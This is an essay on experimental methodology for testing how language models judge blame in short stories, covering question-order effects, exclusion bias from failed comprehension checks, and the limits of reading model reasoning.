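*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how one answer affects another in 22 open models. The models received pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's answer to the first question. This choice changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by an average of 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

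A model's answer to one question can make it more or less likely to give the same answer to the next, so an experimenter can't correct for this effect by assuming that models will answer consistently. In one model, a "yes" to the first question made a second "yes" more likely in 12% of question pairs when the prompt described a survey, but in 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

These figures probably overstate the problem for simple factual questions. Armstrong inserted answers that the models might never have given, whereas models usually answer an easy question about a story correctly. The questions were also about general categories and opinions, not stories, and the study didn't compare a correct earlier answer with no earlier question. But the study is still a good reason not to assume that the effect is negligible.

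Researchers who study people sometimes put the comprehension questions last. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) describes an experiment that first recorded whether people accepted a recommendation and then tested whether they understood the explanation. The test came second so that it wouldn't direct their attention to particular details. The explanation was no longer visible during the test, so the test also measured memory. Memory isn't a problem for models, but a model that has just called Ines blameless may be more likely to answer that somebody had taken over her job.

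Asking about the scenario in a separate conversation avoids both kinds of influence, but it tests a different reading of the scenario. The model may overlook the roses when it rates Ines and notice them when asked about them. A perfect score in separate conversations therefore shows that the model can find the fact, but doesn't show that it did so when it made the judgment.

An experimenter can copy a conversation with a model, so the best arrangement is probably to get the rating first, then ask one factual question in each of several copies. That way, the questions can't affect the rating or one another. Asking factual questions in fresh conversations as well would show whether giving the rating had influenced the answers. The experimenter could also ask the questions before the rating in a third set of runs and measure how much this changes the ratings.

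### Should the story spell out what it implies?

Stating an implied fact can prevent a misreading, as it did for GPT-4 in the stories about transparent containers. The experimenter could add "She thought the tomatoes were in good hands" to the story about Ines. But this draws attention to her belief, which is the subject of the experiment. Kilov and colleagues criticised moral vignettes for likewise pointing out what matters.

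It also creates a problem for the other version, which needs a matching sentence. "She knew that nobody would water the tomatoes" would turn Ines from someone who was perhaps careless into someone who knowingly let the plants die. The effect on blame would probably grow, but mainly because the experiment now compares two different things.

A better solution is to clarify the facts from which a reader can infer the belief. The sister could write "I'll water the roses from tomorrow, but I can't do the tomatoes." This leaves less room for misunderstanding without describing anyone's thoughts, though it also makes Ines's behaviour look worse. The experimenter can test the model on both the implicit and the explicit texts. If the effect is about the same in both, misreading probably had little influence on it. If the effect is larger with the explicit texts, many errors on the factual questions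 about the implicit texts would suggest misreading, while near-perfect answers would suggest that the extra words changed the judgment in some other way.

### What to do with failed checks

Dropping every run in which the model got the facts wrong can produce a false result, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable. If the version of the story affects which runs fail the check, the groups are no longer comparable once the failures are dropped.

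Suppose a model ignores Ines's excuse completely. Half of the texts are brief, and half also describe how Paul raised the tomatoes from seed. The model blames Ines in 30% of the brief texts and 90% of the detailed ones, whatever the sister offers. It always identifies the offer correctly in the first version, but in the second it overlooks the word "roses" in 60 of the 100 detailed texts, which are longer.

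| | Offer to water the tomatoes | Offer to water the roses |
|---|---|---|
| Ines blamed, brief texts | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Ines blamed, detailed texts | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Ines blamed, all runs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Runs that fail the check | 0 | 60, all detailed |
| Ines blamed, runs that pass | 120 of 200 (60%) | 66 of 140 (47%) |

With all runs included, the difference is zero, which is correct. After the exclusions, the model appears to blame Ines *less* when she has no excuse, because most of the remaining roses texts are brief. The experimenter could avoid this error by comparing brief texts only with brief texts and detailed texts only with detailed texts, but this works only for differences the experimenter has recorded. Equal failure rates don't rule out the error either, because the failures could come mainly from detailed texts in one version and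 brief texts in the other.

Montgomery and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an experiment on 1,182 people. Participants read about a judge, and some also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who afterwards rated her political views as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The information had made the judge look more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after learning it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without learning it.

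A review of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals found that about a quarter had dropped participants for reasons that the experiment itself could have affected. The review recommends checking attention before assigning people to groups and analysing everyone in their assigned group.

In their second experiment, Nunes and colleagues similarly put an attention check before the scenario ratings and stopped any run that failed it, so failure couldn't depend on which customer had broken the restaurant's rule. This left Gemini 3 Flash with only 18,714 of a possible 30,560 ratings. A question about the sister's offer can't come first, because the model has to read one version of the story to answer it.

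The experimenter should therefore include every run in the main analysis and report the result for successful runs beside it. The experimenter can also calculate how much the failures could change the result. If the model had blamed Ines in all 60 failed runs, the rate for the roses version would be 63%, and if it had blamed her in none, the rate would be 33%. The roses version could therefore have produced anywhere from 27 points less blame than the other version to 3 points more, and that range is too wide to support any conclusion.

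Analyzing all runs avoids the exclusion bias, but the misreadings still distort the effect, and no calculation fully solves both problems. When failures are common, rewriting the story until they are rare in both versions and then collecting new ratings is better.

### Can an experimenter just read the model's reasoning?

Reading a model's written reasoning may be simpler than asking so many questions, and it can reveal some mistakes. If a model writes that the sister promised to water the tomatoes, but in the story she offered to water the roses, the model has misread the story. But a correct summary doesn't show that the model used every fact in its judgment, as Claude's answer about the flower on the suitcase illustrates.

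People are also poor at working out which parts of a model's reasoning matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B wrote about simple maths problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it had depended on the removed sentence.

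Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each, they picked which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. They averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Even when at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. They did better on DeepSeek's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%).

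One question concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the distance is an obvious choice. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model started to plan its next step instead of repeating the distance.

This example also shows a limitation of the study. After the researchers removed the sentence that repeated the distance, the model could still find the distance in the original problem. Also, a change in the next sentence doesn't necessarily change the final answer. The participants may have looked for the sentence that justified the later one, which is a reasonable way to read an argument but not what the test measured. The results therefore show that people can't reliably tell by reading which sentences influenced what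 the model wrote next, but not that the reasoning was false or that people can't spot a factual mistake in it.

An experimenter can use the same method to check whether a sentence about the sister's offer influenced the rating. With an open model, the experimenter changes "roses" to "tomatoes" in the reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares the new rating with the old one. If the rating doesn't change, the sentence may have had no influence, or the model may have relied on the story, where the word is still "roses".
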